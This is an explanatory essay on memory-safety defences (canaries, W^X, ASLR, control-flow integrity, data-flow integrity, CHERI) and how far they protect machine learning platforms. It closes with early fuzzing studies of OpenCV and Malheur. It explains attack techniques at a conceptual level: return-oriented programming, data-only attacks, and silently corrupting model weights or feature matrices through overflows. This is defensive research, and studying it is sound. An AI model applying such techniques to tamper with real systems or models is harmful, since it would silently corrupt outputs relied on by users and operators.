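# Classical memory-safety research and machine learning platforms: which defences carry over

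## Memory errors and the parts of a machine learning platform

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the intended region of memory, or in memory it has already released. An attacker who can provoke one may gain some control over what the program does next. Memory errors are most common in C and C++, which let a programmer compute an address and write to it without an automatic check that the address is valid. Since the 1990s, researchers have built many defences against attacks that exploit these errors, mostly for operating systems, browsers and network servers.

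A machine learning platform is all the software and hardware that trains or runs a model. Much of it is ordinary C++, with the usual memory errors. It also holds millions or billions of learned numbers that determine its output, does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), and loads large files made by strangers. Which defences made for general software protect all of such a system, which protect only part of it, and which don't protect it?

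### How a program's memory is laid out

The operating system gives each running program an address space, a range of numbered bytes that the program can use as if it had the machine to itself. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook *Operating Systems: Three Easy Pieces*, draws a toy address space of 16 kilobytes. The program's instructions, called its code, fill the first kilobyte. The heap begins just after the code and grows toward higher addresses. The stack begins at 16 KB and grows toward lower addresses, so the two can expand into the free space between them. Real programs have more regions, and a program with several threads has several stacks, but code, heap and stack are enough to follow most attacks.

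The heap holds data whose size the programmer could not know in advance. An uploaded picture is usually stored there. The program requests a block of memory, uses it and later frees it. The stack holds short-lived data. Each time one function calls another, the program adds the new function's arguments and local variables to the stack, along with a return address, the location of the instruction to resume at when the function finishes. On a typical processor, the return address is a number in writable memory, a few bytes away from ordinary variables, and the processor jumps to whatever address is stored there.

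### Three kinds of error

In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory (a buffer) than it can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next. Suppose a program keeps an image's label in an 8-byte buffer and the image's width, 640 pixels, in the next two bytes, which are 02 80 in hexadecimal (two digits per byte). C ends a piece of text with an extra zero byte, so an eight-letter label needs nine bytes. If the program copies in a label without checking its length, the memory changes as follows.

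| Label copied in | Bytes 1 to 8 (label) | Bytes 9 and 10 (width) | Width the program now reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | 02 80 | 640 |
| airplane | 61 69 72 70 6C 61 6E 65 | 00 80 | 128 |
| airplanes | 61 69 72 70 6C 61 6E 65 | 73 00 | 29,440 |

With "airplane", a single zero byte is written past the end of the label and the width drops to 128. The program continues with a narrower picture and shows no error message. With "airplanes", the width becomes 29,440, and a loop that reads that many pixels per row will run far past the end of the image and either crash or read data that belongs to something else. If the bytes after the label had held a return address, the extra text would have changed where the program went next.

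A use-after-free occurs when a program frees a heap block but keeps a pointer to it (a stored address) and uses that pointer later. This can happen even when every length is correct. By then, another part of the program may have received the same block, as MITRE's *CWE-416* explains in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. On a server, memory that held one user's request may now hold another's, so a read through the old pointer can leak the second user's data and a write can corrupt it. If the block now holds a C++ object that contains function addresses, a write can also redirect execution.

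An integer overflow is an arithmetic error that often leads to a memory error. A 32-bit unsigned integer can count to 4,294,967,295 and then wraps round to zero. MITRE's *CWE-190* takes an example from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. The program read a response count from an incoming message, multiplied it by 4 bytes, and requested a buffer of that size. A count of 1,073,741,824 makes the product exactly 2³², which wraps to zero, so the program gets an empty buffer and then writes the responses past its end.

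Another of MITRE's examples, a table of images, is closer to machine learning. At 10,000 bytes per image, a table of 429,497 images needs 4,294,970,000 bytes, but a 32-bit size wraps around to 2,704 bytes, too few for one image. Machine learning code routinely does this kind of multiplication, because the number of elements in an array is the product of its dimensions, and the dimensions often come from a file or a request.

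### What an attacker may want

Crashing the program is the easiest way to exploit a memory error. Almost any wild write will do it, and the attacker doesn't need to know the memory layout. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, lists heap overflows, integer overflows and floating-point exceptions among the causes of crashes. A crashed chatbot is a nuisance, but an outage does more harm in autonomous vehicles and factory inspection lines, which the survey also names.

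An attacker gains more by running code on the machine, but this takes more work. The usual method is control-flow hijacking, in which the attacker uses the memory error to overwrite a return address or a function pointer so that the program executes instructions in an order the attacker chose. The attacker can then access everything the server's account can, which may include other users' prompts, passwords for neighbouring systems and the model itself.

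An attacker may also want the model to give a wrong answer while everything seems to work. Security researchers call this a data-only attack, because the program follows its normal paths and only the values in memory differ. The label that turned a width of 640 into 128 is a small, harmless example. Models make mistakes anyway, so an operator who sees a stop sign classified as a speed limit has little reason to suspect memory corruption. A changed number may leave no trace except the wrong answer, whereas a crash leaves a log entry and foreign code does something the program never did before.

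Memory errors can also leak secrets. A leak often helps with the attacker's other aims, because an attacker who can read addresses knows where to write.

### One request, from the picture to the answer

When a user sends a compressed photograph to a service that recognises traffic signs, an image library, typically written in C or C++, parses the file. It reads the width and height from the header, requests a buffer and unpacks the pixels into it. The application then scales the picture to the format the model requires. For MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition network that *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example, that format is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

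Those numbers form a tensor, an array with any number of dimensions. In memory it is less grand. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used framework (a library in which developers build and run models), describes the storage underneath as one contiguous, one-dimensional run of bytes. A few extra values tell the software how to interpret it: the data type, the shape, the offset at which the data begins, and the stride, which is the step from one element to the next in each dimension. If the picture lies in memory row by row, the strides are 672, 3 and 1, and the value at row *r*, column *c* and colour *k* sits at position

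672*r* + 3*c* + *k*.

Counting from zero, the last valid position is 150,527. If the shape wrongly gives 225 rows, the first value of the extra row is at position 150,528, just outside the buffer. The formula computes both positions in the same way, so only a separate check can detect that the second is out of bounds.

The framework copies the tensor to the GPU and multiplies it by the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs. MobileNetV1's first layer has 864 weights, arranged as 32 filters of 27. At each position, the GPU takes a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with three colour values each, multiplies these 27 values by a filter's 27 weights, and adds up the products. The results pass through the remaining layers, and the last layer produces a score for each kind of sign. The application copies the scores back to main memory and returns the name of the sign with the highest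 score.

A prompt to a language model takes a similar path. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an integer, and the GPU runs those integers through the model's layers. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the weights. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the conversation.

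The developer of such a service writes mostly Python. Python is too slow for the arithmetic, as Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) points out, so one line of Python sets off a chain of calls into faster code. A C++ layer, the dispatcher, picks the implementation that suits the data type and the device. That implementation launches a GPU kernel, a function that runs on the graphics processor in many parallel threads. For Nvidia's GPUs, developers write kernels in CUDA, an extension of C++. To get the most out of the hardware, they often write this code by hand and fill it with what *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) calls "intricate pointer arithmetic".

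Python and C++ handle memory errors quite differently, although Banerjee and colleagues group them together as languages that lack type safety. Ordinary Python code that reads past the end of a list gets an error message, while C++ code that does the same with an array usually gets whatever bytes are there. However, Python's check covers only Python's own objects and doesn't apply inside the C++ code that Python calls.

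Memory errors can also arise at the border between the languages. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rise From The Ashes* that the upper layer often sets the rules, such as how many dimensions an input may have, while the lower layer, which is tuned for speed, may compute addresses on the assumption that the input has already been checked against them. If it hasn't, an input with an impossible shape can reach code that looks correct on its own. This may cause a crash, expose memory or silently produce a wrong result, all of which an attacker might want.

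### Who supplies the input

Users, who can be anyone on a public service, supply the pictures and prompts. They therefore control the bytes that the image parser reads and, within limits, the length and shape of the resulting tensors.

Data suppliers provide the examples a model learns from. These often come from the open web or outside firms, and the training machines read every file with the same kind of parser that handles user uploads. A malformed image in a training set can therefore reach a machine that no outside user can contact.

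Model authors supply the model file, which contains the weights, the list of layers and the shape of every tensor. Many operators download these files from strangers. The file is far larger than any request, and the loader reads sizes and offsets from it. Some formats can also carry code.

Banerjee and colleagues list similar parties, but mostly as owners of secrets: the user's private queries, the data owner's private records and the model owner's valuable weights. For memory errors, it is more useful to treat these parties as sources of bytes that some C++ function has to parse. The survey also lists the developers of third-party components, who supply the code itself. A bug in one popular library reaches every platform that includes it.

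### Where the weights sit

The framework splits its record of a model between main memory and GPU memory. In main memory, Oygenblik and colleagues found a chain of small objects for each layer. One holds the layer's type and a pointer to the next object, which holds the tensor's shape and another pointer. The last object holds the address of the data. If the layer runs on the GPU, that address is in the GPU's own memory, which the main processor cannot read directly. The data there is raw numbers, stored one buffer after another with no names, shapes or markers, so an observer without the records in main memory cannot tell where one tensor stops and the next begins.

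This split changes what an overflow can hit. On the stack, a few extra bytes may overwrite a return address. In the buffers that hold a model's layers, they overwrite other numbers, and the next kernel multiplies by the changed values as usual. In the small objects in main memory, one altered pointer could make the framework use the wrong data for an entire layer.

The blocks of weights are very large. *WKVQuant* (2024) calculates that a language model's 13 billion weights take up about 26 GB when each is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). This is consistent with *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), where the weights of a model this size fill roughly 65% of a GPU's 40 GB of memory. Much of the rest goes to the KV cache, which the server allocates and frees request by request.

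Speed explains both where the weights sit in GPU memory and how long they stay there. The server copies them from main memory to the GPU before it handles any input, as *Oneiros* (2025) describes, because moving 26 GB again for each request would leave the processor idle. The kernels then read the weights on every pass. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, or about 13 terabytes of reading, although a server can share each pass among several users. GPUs read neighbouring addresses fastest. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that PyTorch therefore reserves large contiguous regions, and that vLLM, a popular inference server (a program that loads a model and answers requests with it), gives each layer's weights contiguous blocks. The weights end up in roughly the order in which the server loads and uses them, so their positions are fairly predictable.

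During training, the framework repeatedly rewrites the weights, so later updates may undo a stray change. A model in service normally has fixed weights. Jain and colleagues describe the GPU's memory at that stage as in effect read-only because the kernels never write to the weights, but this does not by itself mean that the hardware blocks writes. If an attacker corrupts the buffer that holds a prompt, only one answer suffers, whereas a corrupted weight stays in place for every later request from every user until the operator reloads the model.

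## 1996 to 2016: defences that protect a program's control flow

Researchers built most of the memory defences in today's compilers and operating systems in response to particular attacks. For about two decades, those attacks mainly aimed to make a program run instructions the attacker chose. Changing one of a model's weights is a different kind of attack, and whether an older defence helps against it depends on when the defence acts.

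*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) divides an attack that takes over a program into six steps. First, the attacker makes a pointer invalid, for instance by pushing it past the end of a buffer. Second, the program reads or writes through that pointer. Third, the write changes something useful to the attacker, such as a return address. Fourth, the new value must be the address of the code the attacker wants to run, so the attacker must know where that code is in memory. Fifth, the program loads the changed address and jumps to it. Sixth, the code at that address runs.

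Breaking the chain at any step stops the attack. Guarding the first two steps adds the most overhead, because programs read and write memory constantly and jump to computed addresses much less often. Guarding the last two adds less, but doesn't stop an attack that succeeds without reaching them.

### Injected code, canaries and W^X

The classic attack is stack smashing. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* (Aleph One, 1996) defines it as writing past the end of an array that a function keeps on the stack, which can make the function return to a random address. An attacker can choose that address by supplying input that contains machine instructions and is long enough to overwrite the return address with the input's own location. When the function returns, the processor runs the input as code. Buffer overflows had been notorious since the Morris worm of 1988, according to *StackGuard* (Cowan,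 Pu and colleagues, 1998).

StackGuard extends a C compiler to detect overflows that overwrite a function's return address. Each compiled function begins by placing a secret value, called a canary, between its local variables and the return address, and checks that value just before returning. An overflow that writes through memory byte by byte cannot reach the return address without overwriting the canary, and an attacker who doesn't know the value cannot restore it. Szekeres and colleagues report an average slowdown of under 1%, and compilers now add canaries routinely.

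When StackGuard was still new, Newsham (1997) pointed out in *Re: StackGuard*, a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, that the canary protects only the return address. Overflows can still change other local variables, global variables and everything on the heap. An attacker can also bypass the canary, either by using an unchecked array index to overwrite the return address without touching the canary, or by reading the secret value from the stack.

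The next defence acts at the last step of the attack, when the processor would run the injected instructions. The processor applies a set of permissions to each page of memory, a block of typically 4 kilobytes. Under the W^X rule ("write or execute"), a page may be writable or executable but not both, so a program cannot change its code pages or run anything on its stack or heap. An attacker can still inject instructions and redirect a return address to them, but the processor then raises a fault. Szekeres and colleagues put the slowdown at zero because the hardware does the checking. The one regular exception to the rule is for programs that generate machine code as they run, such as the JavaScript engines in browsers, which need memory that they can first write and then execute.

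### Reused code and random addresses

W^X does not stop an attacker from running code that the program already contains. In a return-to-libc attack, the overflow replaces the return address with the address of an existing function in the C library, such as the one that runs a shell command, and puts that function's arguments on the stack. Shacham (2008), in *Return Oriented Programming*, credits a programmer known as Solar Designer with this attack in 1997, and another, Nergal, with chaining several such calls in 2001.

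Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that removing dangerous functions from the library does not stop these attacks, because an attacker does not need to call any functions. The attack uses gadgets, short runs of instructions that end in a return. The attacker fills the stack with a list of gadget addresses. Each return instruction takes the next address off the stack and jumps there, so this list, which is only data, determines which gadgets run and in what order. One gadget may load a number, the next add to it, and a third store the result.

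Gadgets are plentiful on x86 processors, partly because instructions vary in length and a jump can land in the middle of one. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from Linux. The five bytes 25 CD 80 00 00 form a harmless arithmetic instruction, but a processor that starts at the second byte reads CD 80, an unintended call to the operating system. The technique also works on SPARC, a very different kind of processor, and *Return-Oriented Programming* (Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, 2012) describes it as Turing-complete, meaning that a chain of gadgets can carry out any computation. W^X does not prevent this, because every instruction comes from an executable page.

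Code reuse depends on knowing addresses, so defenders responded at the fourth step. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places the stack, heap and libraries at unpredictable positions each time the program starts. After a restart, a list of gadget addresses that used to work points to the wrong places, and an attack that uses it will probably crash the program.

Early versions of ASLR gave incomplete protection. On 32-bit machines, there were few enough possible positions for an attacker to find the right one by repeated guessing. Around 2012, most Linux distributions randomized the libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, because a 32-bit program compiled to run at any address was about 10% slower on average. Leaked addresses are a more lasting problem. ASLR usually moves a library as one block, so the distances inside it stay the same, and an attacker who learns the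 address of one function can calculate the rest.

Szekeres and colleagues list six real exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat W^X and ASLR together in this way. The Firefox exploit used a memory error to overwrite the stored length of a JavaScript string, which let a script read memory far past the string's end. The exploit against the file server ProFTPD changed the pointer to the message that announces a completed transfer, so the server sent part of its own memory over the network. Canaries stopped none of the six exploits, because the attackers took control through function pointers rather than return addresses.

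### Checking every jump

Canaries and ASLR both rely on a secret. Abadi and colleagues wanted a defence that would work even if an attacker could change any of the program's data at any time. Their method, control-flow integrity (CFI), acts at the fifth step by checking the jump, and doesn't try to prevent the pointer from being corrupted.

An analysis produces a control-flow graph, a map of all the jumps, calls and returns that the program can legitimately make. Most have a fixed target and need no check. For those whose target is computed as the program runs, a tool rewrites the program to put a label at each legitimate target and check for that label before the program goes there. In the paper's example, a sorting routine receives a pointer to a comparison function, either "less than" or "greater than". Both functions begin with the label 17, and the routine checks for 17 before calling.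 If an attacker has replaced the pointer with the address of some other function, the labels differ and the program stops.

Abadi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the labels occur nowhere else in the code and the program can neither change its code nor execute its data. CFI therefore depends on W^X. Checking by hand, they found that CFI would have stopped nearly all the attacks they studied, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. It would have missed Nimda, which tricked a server into launching a dangerous program by a route that the control-flow graph allows. On a standard set of processor-heavy programs, the checks added 16% to running time on average and 45% at worst.

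Returns need a stricter check than the control-flow graph provides. If a program calls the sorting routine from two places, both are valid places to return to, and an attacker can swap one for the other without violating the graph. A shadow stack prevents this swap by keeping a second copy of each return address in a separate area, which the program compares with the first before returning. Szekeres and colleagues built a simple version that slowed programs by 5% on average but left the second copy unprotected.

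They also found that techniques with more than about 10% overhead rarely get adopted. CFI was harder to deploy because a precise control-flow graph requires analysing the whole program at once, and most programs load separately compiled libraries. It reached ordinary developers in a less precise form. In *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM*, Tice, Roeder and colleagues added checks on indirect calls and jumps to the two main open-source C++ compilers, and noted that earlier implementations had been research prototypes.

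### Guarding the pointers themselves

CFI detects a bad code pointer when the program uses it. Preventing the corruption at the third step looked harder. Szekeres and colleagues called it infeasible on its own because most code pointers must stay writable. A use-after-free can also make the program load the wrong function address without anyone overwriting a pointer.

*Code-Pointer Integrity* (Kuznetsov, Szekeres and colleagues, 2014), which shares three of the survey's four authors, showed how to do this by protecting a wider set of pointers. The set contains every pointer to code and every pointer through which the program might reach one, directly or through other pointers. The compiled program stores these in a safe region of memory that ordinary writes cannot reach, most of them with the bounds of the object that each may point to, and checks them whenever it uses them. All other data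 stays where it was and is not checked.

The scheme is fast because only 6.5% of pointer operations in the test programs needed protection. The average slowdown was 2.9% for C programs and 8.4% for C and C++ programs together, whereas full memory safety would have at least doubled the running time. The system stopped every attack in a standard test suite, and the researchers compiled a complete FreeBSD operating system with it. The guarantee holds only while attackers cannot reach the safe region. In 2015, other researchers broke into a version that protected the region only by hiding it at a random address.

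In exchange for that speed, the paper's threat model excludes attacks that modify or leak data other than code pointers.

### Attacks that change only data

Such attacks were well known by then. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, suspected that attackers targeted return addresses because it was easy, and would turn to other data once defences made it hard. They tested this on published bugs in real servers that already had exploits that ran foreign code, and tried to do equal damage without changing any of the program's jumps.

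One target was WU-FTPD, a widely used file server. It runs with full administrator rights but drops to the rights of the logged-in user, briefly regaining the higher rights when it sets up a transfer. To drop them again, it looks up the user's ID number in memory. The researchers logged in as an ordinary user and used a memory error to change that number to 0, the administrator's number. At the next transfer, the server raised its rights as usual, then read the changed number and kept administrator rights. The user could now replace the system's password file, even though the server had run only its own instructions in a permitted order.

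An SSH server, used for remote login, has a variable that records whether the user has given a correct password. The researchers used an oversized packet to make this variable non-zero, and the server opened a session even though the password check had failed. They had switched off a checksum test that would have rejected the packet, but other people had already published a way to compute the checksum. They also attacked two web servers and a Telnet server. Each attack gave the intruder the same rights as a code-running attack on the same bug.

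Chen and colleagues sort the vulnerable data into four kinds: configuration, user input, user identity, and values on which the program bases a decision. They say the list is not complete. Weights resemble configuration because they stay fixed once loaded, and they resemble decision values because every answer depends on them. But the researchers had to study each server's source code to find the few bytes that mattered, whereas a model consists of millions or billions of numbers of the same type.

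These attacks changed one or two values and relied on the server's normal code to do the rest. In *Data-Oriented Programming*, Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016) examined how much an attacker could compute in this way. In their example, modelled on a file server, a loop reads a request into a buffer that is too small and then adds one number to another. The overflow gives the attacker control of the pointers to those two numbers, so each new request can add a number at one chosen address to a number at another. The attacker also controls the counter that ends the loop, and can therefore keep it running for as long as they like. The addition is a gadget, much as in Shacham's attack, but the program reaches it by its normal path.

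The team searched nine real programs and found 7,518 such gadgets, of which 1,273 could be reached from known bugs. Eight of the programs contained enough gadgets to simulate arbitrary computations. The team confirmed this in full for two programs and built three complete attacks that worked with W^X and ASLR enabled. One attack took more than 700 exchanges with the server. Another changed the permissions of read-only pages to disable a form of CFI, so a data-only attack can also make it possible to run foreign code.

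Hu and colleagues note that some programs make this much easier. Browsers contain interpreters, and changing a few bytes can make an interpreter run something new. A machine learning framework already loops through arithmetic on numbers in memory, so an attacker can change the result by changing those numbers, without assembling gadgets.

### Defences that cover all data

A defence against data-only attacks has to check ordinary variables. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) describes one that does. Before the program runs, an analysis lists, for every read, the instructions that could legitimately have written the value. While the program runs, a table records the last instruction to write each four-byte word. At each read, the program looks up that instruction and stops if it is not on the list. In the SSH case, only two instructions may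 set the password variable. The instruction that copied the oversized packet is not one of them, so the next read of the variable raises an alarm.

The method needs no changes to the source code and gives no false alarms. It can miss some attacks, such as an overflow from one field of a structure into the next, because the analysis treats all the fields of a structure as one. The average slowdown on processor-heavy programs was between 44% and 103%. On a web server, response times rose by 0.1% and peak throughput fell by 23%.

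The table takes two bytes for every four bytes of data. The 26 GB of weights in a language model with 13 billion parameters would therefore need a 13 GB table. Together they would fill 39 GB of a 40 GB GPU, leaving almost no memory for users' conversations. A version designed for weights could use far less memory, since a single loader writes all the weights and no other instruction should write to them.

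Szekeres and colleagues describe two schemes with lower overhead. Write integrity testing limits each write instruction to the objects it could legitimately reach, with an average overhead of 10%. Data space randomization, with an overhead of 15%, combines each variable with a secret mask when the program stores it and removes the mask when the program reads it. Neither came into general use, because both need an analysis of the whole program and have trouble with libraries compiled without them. Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* that the threat had not been adequately addressed, and Chong (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*.

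### Memory-safe languages and CHERI

Full memory safety stops an attack at the first two steps, whatever data the attacker is after. Adding it to existing C programs slows them down. SoftBound with CETS, the most complete system in the survey, tracks the bounds and lifetime of every object a pointer refers to, which makes programs take a little over twice as long to run on average. It can also raise false alarms when a program uses unprotected libraries.

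The alternative is to write the program in a language such as Rust or Go, whose ordinary code cannot read or write out of bounds. By 2025 this had become normal for much new systems software. In November 2025 Google reported that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019, after a shift to memory-safe languages for new code. In December 2025 Linux kernel developers stopped treating their use of Rust as experimental.

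Old code changes slowly, and programs in safe languages often depend on it. Kuznetsov and colleagues gave the example of a 3,000-line Python program that relies on 500,000 lines of C in Python's runtime and 2.5 million in the C library. A PyTorch program also relies on the framework's C++ code and GPU kernels.

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, checks memory bounds in the processor and so can protect C and C++ programs once they are recompiled. It replaces each pointer with a capability, which holds an address, the limits of the memory it may reach and the permitted uses. The processor checks the limits and permitted uses at every access. A hidden tag marks each genuine capability, and the processor clears the tag if ordinary data overwrites the capability, so an attacker cannot forge a pointer by writing a number. Protecting freed memory requires additional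 software that finds and cancels the capabilities that still refer to it.

A capability takes 128 bits where an ordinary pointer takes 64. The extra size would hardly matter for weights, because one capability can cover a tensor of any size. The larger obstacle is that the server processors and GPUs that run large models did not have CHERI at the start of 2026. Arm produced research boards with it in 2022, and several firms have since developed small embedded processors with it.

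### A classifier with one altered number

Suppose a program accepts or rejects an input made of two numbers, *a* and *b*. It computes

score = 2*a* − *b* + *c*, with *c* = −0.5,

and accepts if the score is above zero. The input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the program accepts it.

The program stores *c* as a four-byte global variable, right after an eight-byte global buffer. It copies part of each request into the buffer without checking the length. An attacker sends twelve bytes, and the last four overwrite *c* with −2. Only one byte of *c* changes, because the usual floating-point format stores −0.5 as BF 00 00 00 and −2 as C0 00 00 00. The score for (1, 1) is now 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The program runs the same instructions as before up to the final comparison, then takes the branch for rejection, which was always one of its two legal paths.

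| Defence | What happens when *c* changes | Does it detect the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | The overflow is not on the stack, and the canary stays intact | No |
| W^X | The program writes to a writable page and executes nothing on it | No |
| ASLR | The buffer and *c* move together, so *c* still comes right after the buffer | No |
| CFI and shadow stack | Every jump and return goes to a permitted target | No |
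| Code-pointer integrity | *c* is a plain number and lies outside the safe region | No |
| Data space randomization | The program removes the wrong mask and gets an unpredictable number | No, but the attacker cannot choose *c* |
| Data-flow integrity | The table shows that the copying instruction was the last to write *c* | Yes, at the next read |
| Write integrity testing | The copying instruction may write to the buffer but not to *c* | Yes, at the write |
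| Memory-safe language, SoftBound or CHERI | The ninth byte is outside the buffer's bounds | Yes, at the write |

ASLR would do better against an attacker who needs the absolute address of *c*, for instance because the memory error writes to an address given in the request. The attacker would then need a leak or a lucky guess. Data space randomization was meant to make corruption useless by making its effect unpredictable, which is enough to protect a return address. However, about a quarter of all four-byte patterns represent numbers below −1, and any of them would make the classifier reject (1, 1). That chance may be enough for an attacker who only wants wrong answers.

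The "yes" rows depend on where the boundaries between objects lie. If the buffer and *c* were two fields of one structure, data-flow integrity could miss the overflow, and so could CHERI in its usual setting, which gives each structure a single set of bounds. The same problem arises when a framework reserves one large region of memory and divides it among many tensors, unless it gives each tensor its own bounds. A write to the wrong element of the right tensor stays within bounds, so even Rust would allow it.

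Because the program never changes *c* after start-up, it could also place *c* on a separate page and ask the operating system to make that page read-only. The overflow would then cause a fault, and the protection would add almost no overhead. Szekeres and colleagues recommend the same treatment for code pointers that never change. This defence would not stop an attacker who could change page permissions by the means Hu and colleagues used.

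### What the defences took for granted

A systems-security researcher could fairly answer that none of this required a new theory. The survey's model covers any C or C++ program and counts any security-critical data in memory as a target of data-only attacks. Chen and colleagues left their list of vulnerable data open-ended. Full memory safety protects a weight stored after a buffer in the same way that it protects a password flag. On this view, the category of data-only attacks already included attacks on weights in principle, and machine learning platforms mainly needed to adopt known remedies.

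For memory errors in a framework's C++ code, that is largely right. The general theory is less helpful for choosing what to protect when protecting everything is too slow. Szekeres and colleagues point out that which data is security-critical depends on its meaning in the program, so a general defence has to cover every variable. The faster defences were fast because they protected only a small part of memory. None of this work measured how many weights an attacker would have to change, or whether anyone would notice the result. Later studies of machine learning software tested six assumptions behind these choices.

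The first is that an attack succeeds by running the attacker's code. Szekeres and colleagues count a control-flow hijack as successful once that code starts to run. Chen and colleagues dropped this requirement but still judged their attacks by whether they gave the attacker the same control over the server as a hijack would. Someone who wants the classifier to reject (1, 1) doesn't need control over the server. From 2018 on, researchers tried similar attacks on the weights of real models.

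A canary, a CFI check and data-flow integrity all stop the program when they detect a violation, and an attacker's wrong guess against ASLR usually does too. Administrators and testers therefore learned to treat a crash as the sign of failure. The altered classifier gives no such sign, because it keeps running and returns −1, which is a valid score.

A third assumption is that pointers are the data that needs protecting. This is clearest in code-pointer integrity, which leaves more than nine tenths of pointer operations unchecked. A programmer can mark other types of data as sensitive, such as the records of user identity in an operating system. The weights could be marked the same way, but the program reads all of them for every answer, and the scheme is fast because it checks very little.

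The defences also assume that the program runs on a CPU under an operating system that enforces page permissions. CFI fails without those permissions, and researchers later found that GPUs lacked some of the protections that CPU programs rely on. Another assumption is that memory keeps what the program wrote. Abadi and colleagues explicitly ignored hardware faults. Chen and colleagues were partly inspired by experiments with random bit flips, but did not treat the flips as a threat because attackers usually could not cause them. Attackers later gained a way to cause them through Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in nearby rows.

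The last assumption is that data is not code. W^X enforces it by making each memory page either writable or executable, but not both. Return-oriented programming had already shown that a list of addresses can act as a program, and Hu and colleagues showed that ordinary variables can too. The boundary between data and code is even weaker on a machine learning platform. The processor handles the weights as data, but they determine what the model does, and some model files contain instructions that the framework runs when it loads them.

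## 2016 and 2017: the first searches for exploitable bugs in machine learning software

Fuzzing, a popular way to find memory errors, runs a program on many generated inputs and records those that crash it. It works well for bugs that let an attacker take over or disable a machine. But in *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) argued that someone attacking a learning system may want only a silent error, such as a classifier labelling malware as harmless.

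Other researchers were already studying inputs that fool a correctly programmed model. Stevens and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, looked for mistakes in the program around the model. They assumed an attacker who can read the source code and supply some of the inputs, but can't stop other people from supplying theirs. Malware analysis fits these assumptions well because the samples come from many places, including malware writers.

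The researchers went through the stages of a typical learning program and asked what a bug in each could do. Feature extraction, which turns a raw file into numbers, is the only stage that handles outside data directly, so an outside attack has to begin there. Later stages do arithmetic, where an overflow, a loss of precision or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as the square root of −1) can spread through all the calculations that follow. If the function that measures a model's error returns NaN for every training example, training may run forever without improving the model.

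### Turning a wrong answer into a crash

The team used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer. It makes small changes to a starting file, favours changes that reach new parts of the program's code, and saves any file that causes a crash. AFL has no idea what the right answer is, so it ignores wrong ones. Stevens and colleagues left AFL alone and changed the program under test, a technique they call steered fuzzing. For OpenCV, an open-source library for computer vision, it works like this:

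1. The researchers choose a picture in which OpenCV finds a face.
2. Around the code that reads the picture, they add a handler for segmentation faults, the errors that occur when a program touches memory it may not use. The handler ends the program quietly, so AFL takes a real crash for a normal exit.
3. Once OpenCV has read the picture, they turn crashes back on and check how many faces it found. If the number is zero, the program deliberately writes to an invalid address.
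4. AFL keeps changing the picture and saves the versions that crash, which are now those in which OpenCV found no face.

A person still has to look at the saved pictures, because AFL could also bring the face count to zero by ruining the photograph. The method needs a starting input whose correct answer is known, and someone who understands the program well enough to put the check in the right place.

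After 10.1 million changes, AFL produced a photograph that Google Photos displayed clearly but OpenCV drew incorrectly, so OpenCV's detector missed the face. The team repeated the search five times and succeeded each time. The fault was in how OpenCV handled certain JPEG files, and the attack didn't corrupt any memory or depend on the model. Attackers who look for weaknesses in a model itself usually have to study it or send it many queries, whereas this picture worked on the first attempt. Retraining the detector would be a poor remedy, because the error occurs before the detector receives the pixels.

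### Changing other people's data

The team's other main target was Malheur, a tool that groups reports of malware behaviour so that analysts can see which samples belong to the same family. Malheur opens compressed archives with libarchive, a general-purpose library. It then builds a feature matrix, a table of numbers that describes the samples.

A corrupted archive could exploit a memory error in libarchive and trigger another in Malheur, which used an improperly checked input value to decide where in memory to write. This time the researchers made the program crash only if that write landed inside the feature matrix. AFL could then search for archives that overwrote the matrix and, with further conditions, for ones that did more damage.

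Here, one archive could change the numbers describing files that other people had submitted, whereas an ordinary misleading input changes only those describing the attacker's own file. An attacker could get harmless programs grouped with a malware family, or split a real family across several groups to hide a new member. This was a data-only attack like those Chen and colleagues had carried out on servers in 2005, except that the attacker neither gained nor needed any rights on the machine.

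The demonstration ran with ASLR turned off. Stevens and colleagues say that a real attacker could combine the attack with a leak of memory addresses to find the right offset. This may overstate the protection ASLR gives because, as with the two-number classifier, it would do little if the faulty buffer and the matrix moved together. The experiment didn't test whether they do.

In all, the team found seven bugs. Three received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

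| Software | Fault | Effect | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Frees the same heap block twice | Attacker may run code | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Heap corruption from a damaged image | Crash | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Draws some JPEG files incorrectly | Missed face | None |
| libarchive | Heap corruption from a damaged archive | Attacker may run code | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Writes to the heap without a proper bounds check | Samples in the wrong groups | None |
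| Malheur | Loses precision when it shortens a number | None achieved | None |
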